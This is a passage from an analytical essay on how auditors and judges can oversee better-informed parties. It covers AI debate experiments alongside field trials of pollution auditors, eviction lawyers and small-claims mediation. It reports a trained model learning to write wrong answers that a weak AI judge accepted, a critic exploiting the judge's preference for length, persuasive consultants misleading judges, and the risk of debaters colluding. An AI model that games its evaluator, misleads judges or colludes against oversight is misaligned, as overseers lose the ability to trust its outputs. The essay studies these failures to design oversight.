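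Thibaut and Walker's reasoning favours a judge-led inquiry into whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon, because that is largely a factual question. Opposing sides could then reasonably argue about how much risk the public should accept. The two questions may be hard to keep apart. In the 1960s and 1970s, American reformers proposed a "science court" to settle the factual side of policy disputes. At a public hearing in 1976, critics doubted that anyone could separate scientific facts from political and moral questions, and the proposal was never adopted.

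### From students to overseers

The early experiments compared more extreme procedures than most courts use. Diamond and Zeisel point out that continental European lawyers suggest much of the evidence and can question witnesses once the judge has finished, while a forceful American judge sometimes asks questions herself. Finding that people prefer an adversarial procedure to an exaggerated judge-led one therefore doesn't help much in choosing between real courts, and the best procedure could be somewhere between the two extremes. Diamond and Zeisel also wondered whether college students are less willing than other adults to let a third party decide.

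In the Lausanne experiment, 1,000 units were worth 3.60 Swiss francs, so each lawsuit was over only 36 centimes. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release has far more reason to hide a bad result, and can pay people to help. The amounts that students spent or concealed are therefore a poor guide to what companies would do. The finding about clues probably applies better to companies, because a questioner who doesn't know what to ask has the same problem however much money is involved.

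The players also had equal means. The law students bought facts at the same prices, and the doctors and patients in Lausanne started every round with 300 units each, so these experiments can't show what happens when one side has a hundred people and the other has five. *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) examines unequal resources in a theoretical model. In the model, adversarial procedure led to better settlements between equals, but judge-led procedure did better once the inequality was more than moderate. The paper attributes this to the judge's ability to limit how far the richer party slants the information. That again requires a judge who can recognise the slant.

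Finally, the Lausanne players faced a randomly chosen opponent in each round, so nobody could build a reputation or return a favour. This design removes most of the advantages that Galanter attributes to repeat players, as well as the side deals in Tirole's models. It probably makes the judge-led procedure in particular look better than it would in practice, because that procedure depends so much on one person's willingness to ask hard questions. Block and colleagues' referee could not win another contract from Mr Wrong, while an auditor may well hope that the developer will hire it again.

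## Experiments with AI debaters and less capable judges

AI researchers have also been comparing procedures, with AI models in place of lawyers. They are studying how people, or weaker models, can check the answers of a system that knows more than they do, a problem they call scalable oversight. The judges in these experiments know far less than the advocates, much as overseers know far less than AI developers, but the advocates are almost always equally matched.

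### One adviser or two opponents

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train honest models, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Their debaters could choose what to argue and even agree. Most later experimenters assigned the answers, so one debater always had to defend a wrong one.

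In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can usually question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

An auditor who must rely on a developer's own account is roughly in the position of a judge with a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws a similar parallel for anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Debate is more like giving the auditor an ally who has read all the developer's files, whereas Block and colleagues' Mr Right had at most a clue to the hidden fact.

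### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models argued over questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Human judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60 percent of the time. Accuracy was 78 percent with a single AI consultant and 88 percent with a debate. AI judges scored 48, 54 and 76 percent in the same three conditions.

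Software marked every quotation that appeared in the story, so judges could verify what the debaters quoted. Both debaters had the full text, and each could quote what the other left out. Milgrom and Roberts expected competition to work in a similar situation. Under consultancy, judges erred most often because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared skilled human debaters with AI ones. An auditor who depends on a developer's explanations may therefore do worse as the developer becomes more persuasive.

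Debate helped less reliably when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Khan and colleagues found no improvement when stronger models debated ordinary exam questions with a weaker model as judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat letting the AI judge answer alone on some tasks but not others. So the early gains may have come mostly from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked, rather than from better reasoning by the judge.

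Rebuttal seems to have added little to the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, showed a judge the arguments of two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's work. The judge was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a full debate.

### What a wrong adviser does to a judge

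Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, with consultancy.

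Consultancy did the most damage to people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4 to about 56 percent. The sceptics improved under both procedures, and the difference between the two was small enough to be chance. The consultancy results look quite different once they are split by who was right at the start:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
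|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When the consultant was wrong, it persuaded about half of the judges who had first answered correctly to change their answer. Across all rows, judges ended up right 84 percent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 percent of the time when it was wrong.

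Those two figures also show how much depends on making the consultant wrong half the time. If an adviser is right with probability *q*, and people trust it as much as they did here, their accuracy will be

0.37 + 0.47*q*.

Once *q* is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70 percent that debate achieved. A developer's staff are probably right more often than that about routine matters, so an auditor might do better on those with a plain briefing than with a debate. But the judge would still accept nearly two thirds of the errors made by an adviser that is right nine times in ten, and in a safety audit one such error could matter more than all the correct answers.

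### Judges who expect the model to be right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied the more realistic case in which people know that their adviser is usually but not always right. They gave 192 participants hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The advising model's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Everyone could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

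People ended up with the right answer 71 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, but the tests found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, and those are the cases an overseer most needs to catch. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

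In another experiment, people checked a model's long answers by searching online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. An auditor who starts out trusting a developer could likewise trust it more after a round of checks without being any better informed.

### 507 human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with human judges. Each participant judged a specific claim about one of ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Roughly half began with a false general belief about their development. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept a false claim about how the US government regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific claim in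 three turns of up to 100 words each.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. After consultancy, accuracy moved from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change, although people became more confident. The improvement after debate doesn't depend on hiding a text from the judges, as Khan and colleagues did, because nothing was hidden from these judges. They still lacked the facts, though, and the debaters supplied them.

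The nine-point gap between the two procedures' final scores could easily be chance, because the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people. The debate group also started below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so part of its rise may be a recovery from an unlucky start. Even after a debate, people were wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

Carro and colleagues also compared a fixed voting rule with open discussion. Group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when they combined people's separate answers after a debate in a vote that gave confident people more weight. Open discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. A judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more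 often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it, although panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. These results may be a reason for members of an audit team to write down their conclusions before they meet.

### AI judges and AI critics

Weaker AI judges mostly gained little from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, possibly by chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suspect that the AI judges already knew most of the facts, so the debaters had little to add. The larger models were still more accurate than people. AI judges with human-like personas also outperformed people in Rahman and colleagues' study, with 78.5 percent accuracy after debate compared with 70.1 percent for the human participants.

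Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps a weak judge. In their version, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees with it. The weaker judge can see the problem and the solution but may not be able to tell whether the solution works.

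The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and it rose mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong ones. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own. When the judge gpt-oss-20B had no critic, it worked through the problem itself in at least 67 percent of its correct verdicts, but with a critic it did so in at most 31 percent. Aghion and Tirole warned that overseers who share a goal may leave the checking to each other, and something similar seems to have happened here. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an auditor considering hiring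 an outside critic could reasonably ask whether the critic would find errors that the auditor misses, and whether the auditor's own staff would keep looking for them.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. This agrees with the result for separate consultants. Rebuttal may be more useful when the judge is very weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model and found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge.

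Researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. A model trained alone soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it.

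The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer critiques. In early runs its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, but then the critic sometimes didn't have room to explain a difficult point. In an audit, a developer with more resources could gain a similar advantage by writing far more than the auditor can read. A page limit would protect the auditor's time, but it might also keep the side with the more complicated case from explaining it fully.

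### Debaters who are not equals

Few experiments use unequal debaters. In nearly all the work described so far, both debaters are copies of one model and have the same information, whereas real auditors are seldom so evenly matched with the party they audit.

Khan and colleagues set twenty different debaters against one another in a tournament and rated them on the scale used for chess players. Debaters did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. But the judges' reported accuracy comes from debates between copies of the same model, so it doesn't show how often a strong debater with the wrong answer misled the judges.

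The rating formula gives a rough idea of the danger. A debater with a lead of *d* points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Suppose that defending the truth gives a debater an advantage of 100 Elo points. If the debaters are equally skilled, the truthful one wins 64 percent of the time. If the debater defending the wrong answer is 200 points stronger, the truthful one wins only 36 percent of the time, which makes the judge less accurate than a coin toss.

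Two copies of a model can also be unequal debaters when only one is defending what the model believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper by Carro's group, models argued more persuasively for positions they held. This advantage favours the truth only if the model's belief is correct.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested debates with stronger and weaker models in each role. On most of their question sets, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful against the judge. The researchers expected this because the two debaters work against each other, but an auditor facing a much stronger developer can't count on that balance. The researchers also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Tirole's engineer and worker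 had the same opportunity, and it would be especially worrying if the developer supplied both models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) formally models two advisers who can differ in capability, but it too assumes that the judge is weaker than at least one of them.

None of these experiments directly tests what happens when one debater has more information than the other. Such a test would let one debater read the whole story and the other only a few pages, then compare how often judges are right when the better-informed debater argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates in which human judges chose wrongly and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater who was right, usually because it had picked poor quotations. That debater could quote from the whole text. A critic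 who correctly says a model is dangerous but has never seen the developer's test logs would have even less to quote.

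## Field experiments on auditors, inspectors and lawyers

Other researchers, in India and the United States, have tested changes to the procedures used to decide whether a factory closes or a family loses its home. They randomly chose which factories or people each change would affect, so later differences between the affected and unaffected groups are probably due to the change.

### Auditors whom polluters pay

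The Pollution Control Board in the Indian state of Gujarat regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. It can have a plant's water and electricity cut off, but it often doesn't know what the plant is discharging. In 1996 the state's High Court tried to help by requiring plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

These audits had many formal safeguards. Auditors visited three times a year and filled in a standard report. They had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about $480 for an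 audit on average, although the work at a typical textile plant should have cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, it changed the audit in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
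- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

The colleges also repeated some of the readings at the other plants, which kept the old system. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent were over it. The auditors reported 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19 percent in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 in 100 readings.

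Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the central fund paid them. The change therefore made the same firms report more honestly, as well as attracting honest auditors. The case for discretion depends partly on the share of overseers who are honest, so it matters that this share isn't fixed.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of it is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest one percent of readings roughly halves the effect. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

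This pattern matches the way the Board punished plants. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for plants just over the limit. Accurate reports seem to have worked because they reached an overseer that punished the worst offenders. An equally accurate report on an AI model might change little if it went only to the developer.

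The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The effect of each change probably also depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite occasional repeat visits. If a fund assigned auditors but paid them too little, the auditors still couldn't afford to take the samples.

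The repeat readings gave the Board a second source of evidence, which Tirole's factory owner lacked. Tirole saw a danger in rewarding officials for what they find, and the bonus avoided it by paying for accuracy rather than for violations. This remedy works only for things a second person can measure again, not for an auditor's opinion that a developer takes safety seriously. Even in Gujarat, as Duflo and colleagues warn, the people who repeat the readings might start colluding with auditors after more than two years.

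### Twice as many inspections

The Board also has its own inspectors. Its rules called for a visit every 90 days to larger plants with high pollution potential and every year to small ones, but it didn't have enough staff for this. Regional officers decided where to send inspection teams, and 44 percent of plants in the control group got less than one visit a year. An outsider might reasonably suspect that officers neglected some of these plants because of personal connections.

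In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the Board inspects more often but can't choose where the extra visits go. The sample of 960 plants included the 473 from the audit experiment. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, each of 481 plants was due one visit at the start of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. This averages about three visits a year. The Board's usual teams made the visits, and the penalties stayed the same.

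In a working paper with the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) reported that inspections more than doubled. The Board caught many more plants over the limit and issued more citations. But it found no more plants polluting at five or more times the limit, and it imposed no more of its costly penalties. The share of plants that complied rose by only four percentage points, which could be due to chance, and average pollution did not fall significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants already close to the limit.

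This may be because inspections don't do much, or because the extra ones went to the wrong plants. The experiment alone can't show which, because it added visits and took away the Board's choice of plants at the same time.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

To separate the two, Duflo and colleagues built a structural model, a set of equations describing how the regulator and the plants make decisions. In the model, the regulator can't see how much a plant pollutes until it inspects, but it has a rough signal beforehand, which in practice might be an old violation or a neighbour's complaint. It sends its inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most.

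The Board visits dirty plants more often, so ordinary inspection records can't be used to measure how much good a visit does. A naive comparison could even make inspections look harmful. The random visits had nothing to do with how dirty a plant seemed, so the researchers used the experiment to estimate the key quantities in the model. They found that the Board relied heavily on its signal. Half the plants could expect less than one visit a year, while those that looked dirtiest might get ten.

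According to simulations with the model, the visits that the Board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of visits to randomly chosen plants would have.

An invented example shows how a regulator with mediocre information can do so well. Suppose one plant in ten is an extreme polluter. A visit to an extreme polluter prevents 10 tonnes of pollution, because the plant fears closure, while a visit to any other plant prevents 1 tonne. Random visits prevent 1.9 tonnes on average. If the regulator chooses plants on hunches and finds an extreme polluter 52 percent of the time, its visits prevent an average of 5.7 tonnes, three times as much. With perfect information, it would prevent 10 tonnes per visit. Duflo and colleagues likewise concluded that the Board's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

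The threefold figure is an estimate from a simulation that assumes the Board wants to reduce pollution. That assumption would be wrong if officers had been protecting the worst plants in return for favours. But the visits the Board chose to make turned up more extreme polluters than random visits did, whereas protection should have led to fewer.

The 2014 paper used a different model to estimate what an inspection costs a plant in equipment and penalties. The average was $2,650 in the comparison group, where the Board mostly chose its targets, and $1,340 in the group with the extra random visits. This also suggests that the Board knew which plants to inspect, though a costly inspection doesn't necessarily lead to cleaner water.

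### Who pays the auditor and where the inspector looks

The audit and inspection experiments concern different decisions, although the first seems to favour fixed rules and the second discretion. Under the old audit system, auditors decided what number to write down and had a financial reason to write a low one. Taking away the plant's choice of auditor and checking the numbers removed much of that reason. The regional officers decided which plants to visit, and the plants weren't paying them. Random assignment stopped the officers from using their knowledge of local factories, and there was no sign in the experiment that it prevented much corruption.

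The two reforms could support each other, because honest audit reports would help the Board target its own inspections more accurately. A government could similarly set rules about who appoints, pays and rechecks the auditors of AI models, and let its own inspectors decide which models and dangers to look at first.

Freedom to choose whom to inspect is worth less when inspectors know little. Gujarat's officials could draw on years of readings for pollutants with established methods of measurement. A new AI regulator might have few past cases to guide it, so it might do well to choose some of its checks at random until it has more.

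### Lawyers for tenants

The Board lacked facts despite its power. Tenants facing eviction usually know the facts but have no lawyer. According to a 1993 estimate, 98 percent of landlords in New York City's Housing Court had a lawyer, compared with 12 percent of tenants.

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment with 268 poor tenants whose landlords had taken them to court over unpaid rent. The researchers recruited the tenants in 1993 and 1994 from the queue at the Manhattan clerk's office. After a legal-aid lawyer interviewed a tenant, a numbered envelope determined whether the tenant got a volunteer lawyer or returned to the same place in the queue.

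Courts entered judgments against 32 percent of the tenants assigned to get lawyers and 52 percent of the comparison group. The effect of having a lawyer may be larger than this difference, because only 56 percent of the first group got one, as did 4 percent of the comparison group. Courts entered judgments against 22 percent of the tenants who had a lawyer and 51 percent of those who didn't. Tenants assigned to get lawyers were also less likely to miss their hearings and more likely to get an agreement that required the landlord to make repairs or reduce the rent. Their cases took 111 days on average instead of 82, but they filed fewer motions to reopen a case after judgment.

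Most of the volunteers came from corporate law firms, had no background in housing law and took only one or two cases. In Galanter's terms, they were close to being one-shotters themselves. But legal-aid staff who regularly dealt with the court planned the cases with them, so the trial doesn't show how well the volunteers would have done without that help.

The average tenant might gain less than these results suggest, because the programme looked for tenants whom a lawyer was likely to help. The researchers also couldn't afford to find out who actually moved out or whether landlords made the repairs. Later evidence from a much larger programme showed similar benefits. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* used court data from 2016 to 2019 to examine New York's gradual introduction of free lawyers for low-income tenants. Tenants who gained lawyers were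 less likely to lose possession in court and owed less when they lost. The study was not a randomised trial, but it suggests that tenants still benefit when a city expands the service.

### Three trials in Massachusetts

Later trials tested how much a lawyer adds for people who may already have some help. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, studied 129 eviction cases in Massachusetts District Court (sample size from J-PAL's *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*). A legal-aid office offered some tenants a lawyer for the whole case. Nearly all the others got help from one of its lawyers with their written answer to the landlord and requests for evidence, then had to manage alone. About two thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with one third of the others.

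The same researchers got a different result in a Massachusetts Housing Court. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared the offer of a full-time lawyer with referral to a programme that provides a lawyer for the day, and found no statistically significant evidence that the full offer made a difference.

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied people appealing over unemployment benefits. Harvard law students, working under experienced supervisors, offered to represent 78 claimants and turned away 129. Those with the offer won 76 percent of the time and the others 72 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The offer lengthened appeals from about 37 days to 53, because the students needed time to prepare. For about a third of the students' usual clients, whom an official had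 wrongly refused benefits, this delay would mean a longer wait for money they were owed.

| Trial | Help for people without the offer | Result with the offer | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Housing Court, 268 cases | Almost none | 32% had judgments against them | 52% |
| Massachusetts District Court, 129 cases | Help with written documents | About two thirds kept their homes | About one third |
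| Massachusetts Housing Court | A lawyer for the day | No clear difference in who kept their homes | |
| Unemployment appeals, 207 cases | None from the students, but about 39% found help elsewhere | 76% won | 72% |

### Can an active judge replace a lawyer?

The unemployment appeals resemble what Marcus and colleagues want for people without lawyers. Before the hearing, an official had contacted both sides and put together a file. In the hearings that Greiner and Pattanayak watched, the judge explained the issue and always asked the first questions, and then both sides could add facts and cross-examine. A claimant who didn't know what to prove could answer the judge's questions, so a representative had less to do.

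The Massachusetts Housing Court had active officials too. According to *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, housing specialists investigated cases and led forceful mediation sessions, in which they predicted how each case would turn out. If mediation failed, the judge pressed the parties to settle. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* suggests that the officials' involvement may have limited what lawyers could achieve.

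An equal result for the two groups could be good or bad for tenants. Officials may bring everyone up to the standard that a lawyer would reach, or they may push everyone towards the same settlement, whatever a lawyer says. Grillo described mediators who did something like the latter to divorcing mothers. In the unemployment appeals, the high success rate of people without the offer makes the first explanation more plausible.

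In the Manhattan trial, having a sympathetic judge apparently did not fully make up for lacking a lawyer. The court sent every case to one of three judges known for being fair and for helping tenants without lawyers, yet the share of tenants who lost was still 20 percentage points lower among those offered a lawyer. Seron and colleagues thought that lawyers might make an even bigger difference in front of less helpful judges.

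The Manhattan lawyers did much of their work outside the hearing. They worked out how much rent a tenant really owed, and pressed the welfare office when it had paid too little or sent the money to the wrong landlord. Even a judge who asks good questions can't do this from the bench, or question a tenant who never turns up. If active judging replaces lawyers at all, it probably does so where the court also investigates before the hearing, as the unemployment system did. An AI regulator that holds fair hearings would likewise need someone to look for missing test results.

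There are several other explanations for the weak result in the unemployment appeals:

- The people who phoned the students may have been unusually capable or had unusually strong cases. Those without the offer won 65 percent of the appeals they brought, compared with 47 percent for claimants across the state.
- The questions may have been simple enough for most people to handle, such as whether someone had a good reason to quit.
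- Many people without the offer found a lawyer or other representative anyway, which would hide part of the benefit.
- The trial may have been too small. Its results fit anything from a 6-point fall in the success rate to a 16-point rise.

The third explanation can't account for the contrast with Manhattan. The offer raised the share of tenants with a lawyer there by 52 percentage points, from 4 to 56 percent. In the unemployment appeals, it raised the share with a representative by about the same amount, from roughly 39 percent to over 90. But the offer improved results by 20 points in Manhattan and only about 5 in the appeals. With samples this small, though, the 15-point difference could just about be due to chance.

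The two Massachusetts eviction trials differ in even more ways. The lawyer for the day may have been nearly as useful as a full-time lawyer. The legal-aid office in the District Court trial sought out and screened its clients, so it may have found people a lawyer could help more. Its lawyers were also aggressive and confrontational, and J-PAL reports that the researchers wondered whether the Housing Court lawyers' style served their clients best.

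None of these trials varied how active the judge was. A direct test would assign cases at random to an active or a passive judge, and separately offer a lawyer to half the people in each group. If the offer added 20 points in front of a passive judge and 5 in front of an active one, and people without lawyers did better with the active judge, then the judge would be doing part of the lawyer's job. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 1,400 cases, more than twice as many as the Manhattan, District Court and unemployment trials combined.

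## Outcome studies of courts, mediation and arbitration

The trials of legal help changed who had a lawyer but not the court's procedures. Few researchers have been able to assign similar cases to different procedures at random. Most have compared cases that ended in court with cases that ended in mediation, although the parties usually had some say in which they used.

### Small claims in Albuquerque

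Delgado and colleagues predicted that minority parties would fare worse in informal settings than in court. LaFree and Rack tested this on small claims in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (1996). They had found no published study that made the comparison.

The Albuquerque court heard claims of up to $5,000, and the parties could appear without a lawyer. One of three judges decided each case that went to a hearing. In mediation, volunteers, usually in pairs, helped the two sides talk, typically for a little over an hour. They were trained not to give opinions about a settlement or what a court would decide. Most of the minority parties were Hispanic, and "white" here means non-Hispanic white.

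LaFree and Rack divided each award or settlement by the amount of the claim, so a claimant who asked for $1,000 and got $650 scored 0.65. The average was 0.65 in court and 0.61 in mediation, a difference small enough to be chance. The results for particular groups differed more:

| | Court (306 cases) | Mediation (153 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, white male claimants | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Average score, minority male claimants | 0.55 | 0.40 |
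| Gap | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Gap after controls for the type of case and party | 0.08 (could be chance) | 0.20 |
| Gain from having a lawyer, after the same controls | 0.28 | 0.04 (could be chance) |

On a $1,000 claim, the first gap is worth about $180 in court and $310 in mediation. Part of it reflects the kinds of cases people brought. Women and minority claimants were less likely than white men to have a lawyer or to be collecting debts, and claimants collecting debts usually recovered a larger share of what they claimed. After LaFree and Rack controlled for such differences, no ethnic or gender gap in court was statistically significant, but the gap for minority men in mediation was.

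This result is only weak support for Delgado's prediction, because a significant gap in one place and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the two places differ. The adjusted gaps differ by 0.12, and the study's standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The prediction also failed for some groups. Minority respondents (the people facing a claim) did no worse in mediation than in court. White female respondents paid somewhat less than white male respondents in mediation, contrary to Grillo's worry about women, although Grillo was writing about custody disputes.

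The result for lawyers is statistically firmer. Having a lawyer raised a claimant's score by 0.28 in court and by almost nothing in mediation, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Four of the study's six measures of repeat-player status affected results in court, compared with one in mediation. The same data therefore suggest that informality may leave more room for prejudice but gives less of an advantage to the side with a lawyer. Which effect matters more depends on why a party is weak. A poor claimant who faces no prejudice might do better in mediation, while a minority claimant who can afford a lawyer might do better in court.

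There are two reasons for caution about the findings on lawyers. Claimants with lawyers were more likely to refuse mediation, so those who agreed to it may have been unusual. Some also deliberately took less money. One debt collection lawyer said she let debtors tell her how much they could afford because she collected more that way. The study's score counts what a debtor agreed to pay, whether or not the debtor paid it.

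The controls explain why minority men left court with less, but the men still received less money. If a man has no lawyer because he can't afford one, his low award is the kind of disadvantage Galanter described. The adjusted figures suggest only that claimants with similar cases and similar help did about equally well before these judges, whatever their ethnicity.

### Who the mediators and judges were

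The gap between white and minority claimants in mediation depended on whether the mediators were white or minority. With two white mediators, white claimants scored 0.72 on average and minority claimants 0.37. With one white and one minority mediator, the scores were 0.76 and 0.41. With two minority mediators, the scores were 0.61 and 0.50, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap shrank because minority claimants got more and white claimants got less. Only 16 minority claimants had two minority mediators, so the exact figures mean little.

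This finding complicates the comparison with court. One of the three judges was African American and another was Hispanic, and together they heard more than half of the court cases. Pairs of minority mediators handled only 28 percent of the mediations. The smaller gap in court could therefore be partly due to the judges' ethnicity, and not only to the formal procedure. Nobody told the mediators that the study was about ethnicity and gender, but the judges knew, which gave them a reason to be careful about bias.

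LaFree and Rack used interviews and the mediators' own notes to look for the cause of the gap. Respondents conceded less to minority claimants, who dropped their claims almost three times as often as white claimants did (16.7 percent against 5.7 percent). In one case, a Hispanic man had witnesses to vandalism by his white neighbours, who had already confessed to most of the damage. The two white mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours work out what they wanted, whereas a judge would presumably have asked what the damage cost.

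*MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993), the original report on the same cases, nevertheless found that minority claimants were more likely than white claimants to be satisfied with mediation. Minority women were the most satisfied, although they tended to receive less as claimants and pay more as respondents. White women did well in mediation but were the least satisfied.

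Minority claimants accepted something other than money, such as a repair or the return of property, about twice as often as white claimants did. LaFree and Rack left those settlements out because they couldn't put a price on them. Some of these claimants may have got what they wanted, so it is too soon to conclude that minority claimants didn't notice they were losing. But one Hispanic shop owner had asked for the cost of a silver belt buckle that a businessman had damaged, and settled for something else. She rated herself "very satisfied" with the outcome, even though she said that she was not happy with it and had not been comfortable confronting him.

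The mediation figures also leave out more than ninety cases, over a third of those mediated, in which the two sides never agreed. A court always reaches a result, so the court average includes stubborn claimants and hopeless claims, while the mediation average covers only people who accepted an offer. The true gap in mediation was wider than it looks if minority claimants who received insulting offers walked out, but it could be narrower if they accepted those offers while white claimants held out. The researchers chose at random which cases to invite to mediation, but parties could refuse, and about a quarter of the court cases had already been through a failed mediation. The study therefore compares two sets of finished cases and is not a randomised trial.

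### Is it the forum or the type of case?

An older dispute about small claims involves the same selection problem. Researchers in the early 1980s found that mediation produced more compromises than trials did, and people were more likely to pay what they had agreed to than what a judge had ordered. Vidmar (1984), in *The Small Claims Court*, argued that differences between the cases explained much of this.

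His example is a customer whose builder bills him $900 for a fireplace. The customer agrees that he owes $600 but refuses to pay the rest, and the builder sues for the full amount. If the judge awards $600, court records show the builder winning two thirds of his claim, although he has lost the whole argument. Vidmar therefore measured

(award − amount admitted) / (claim − amount admitted),

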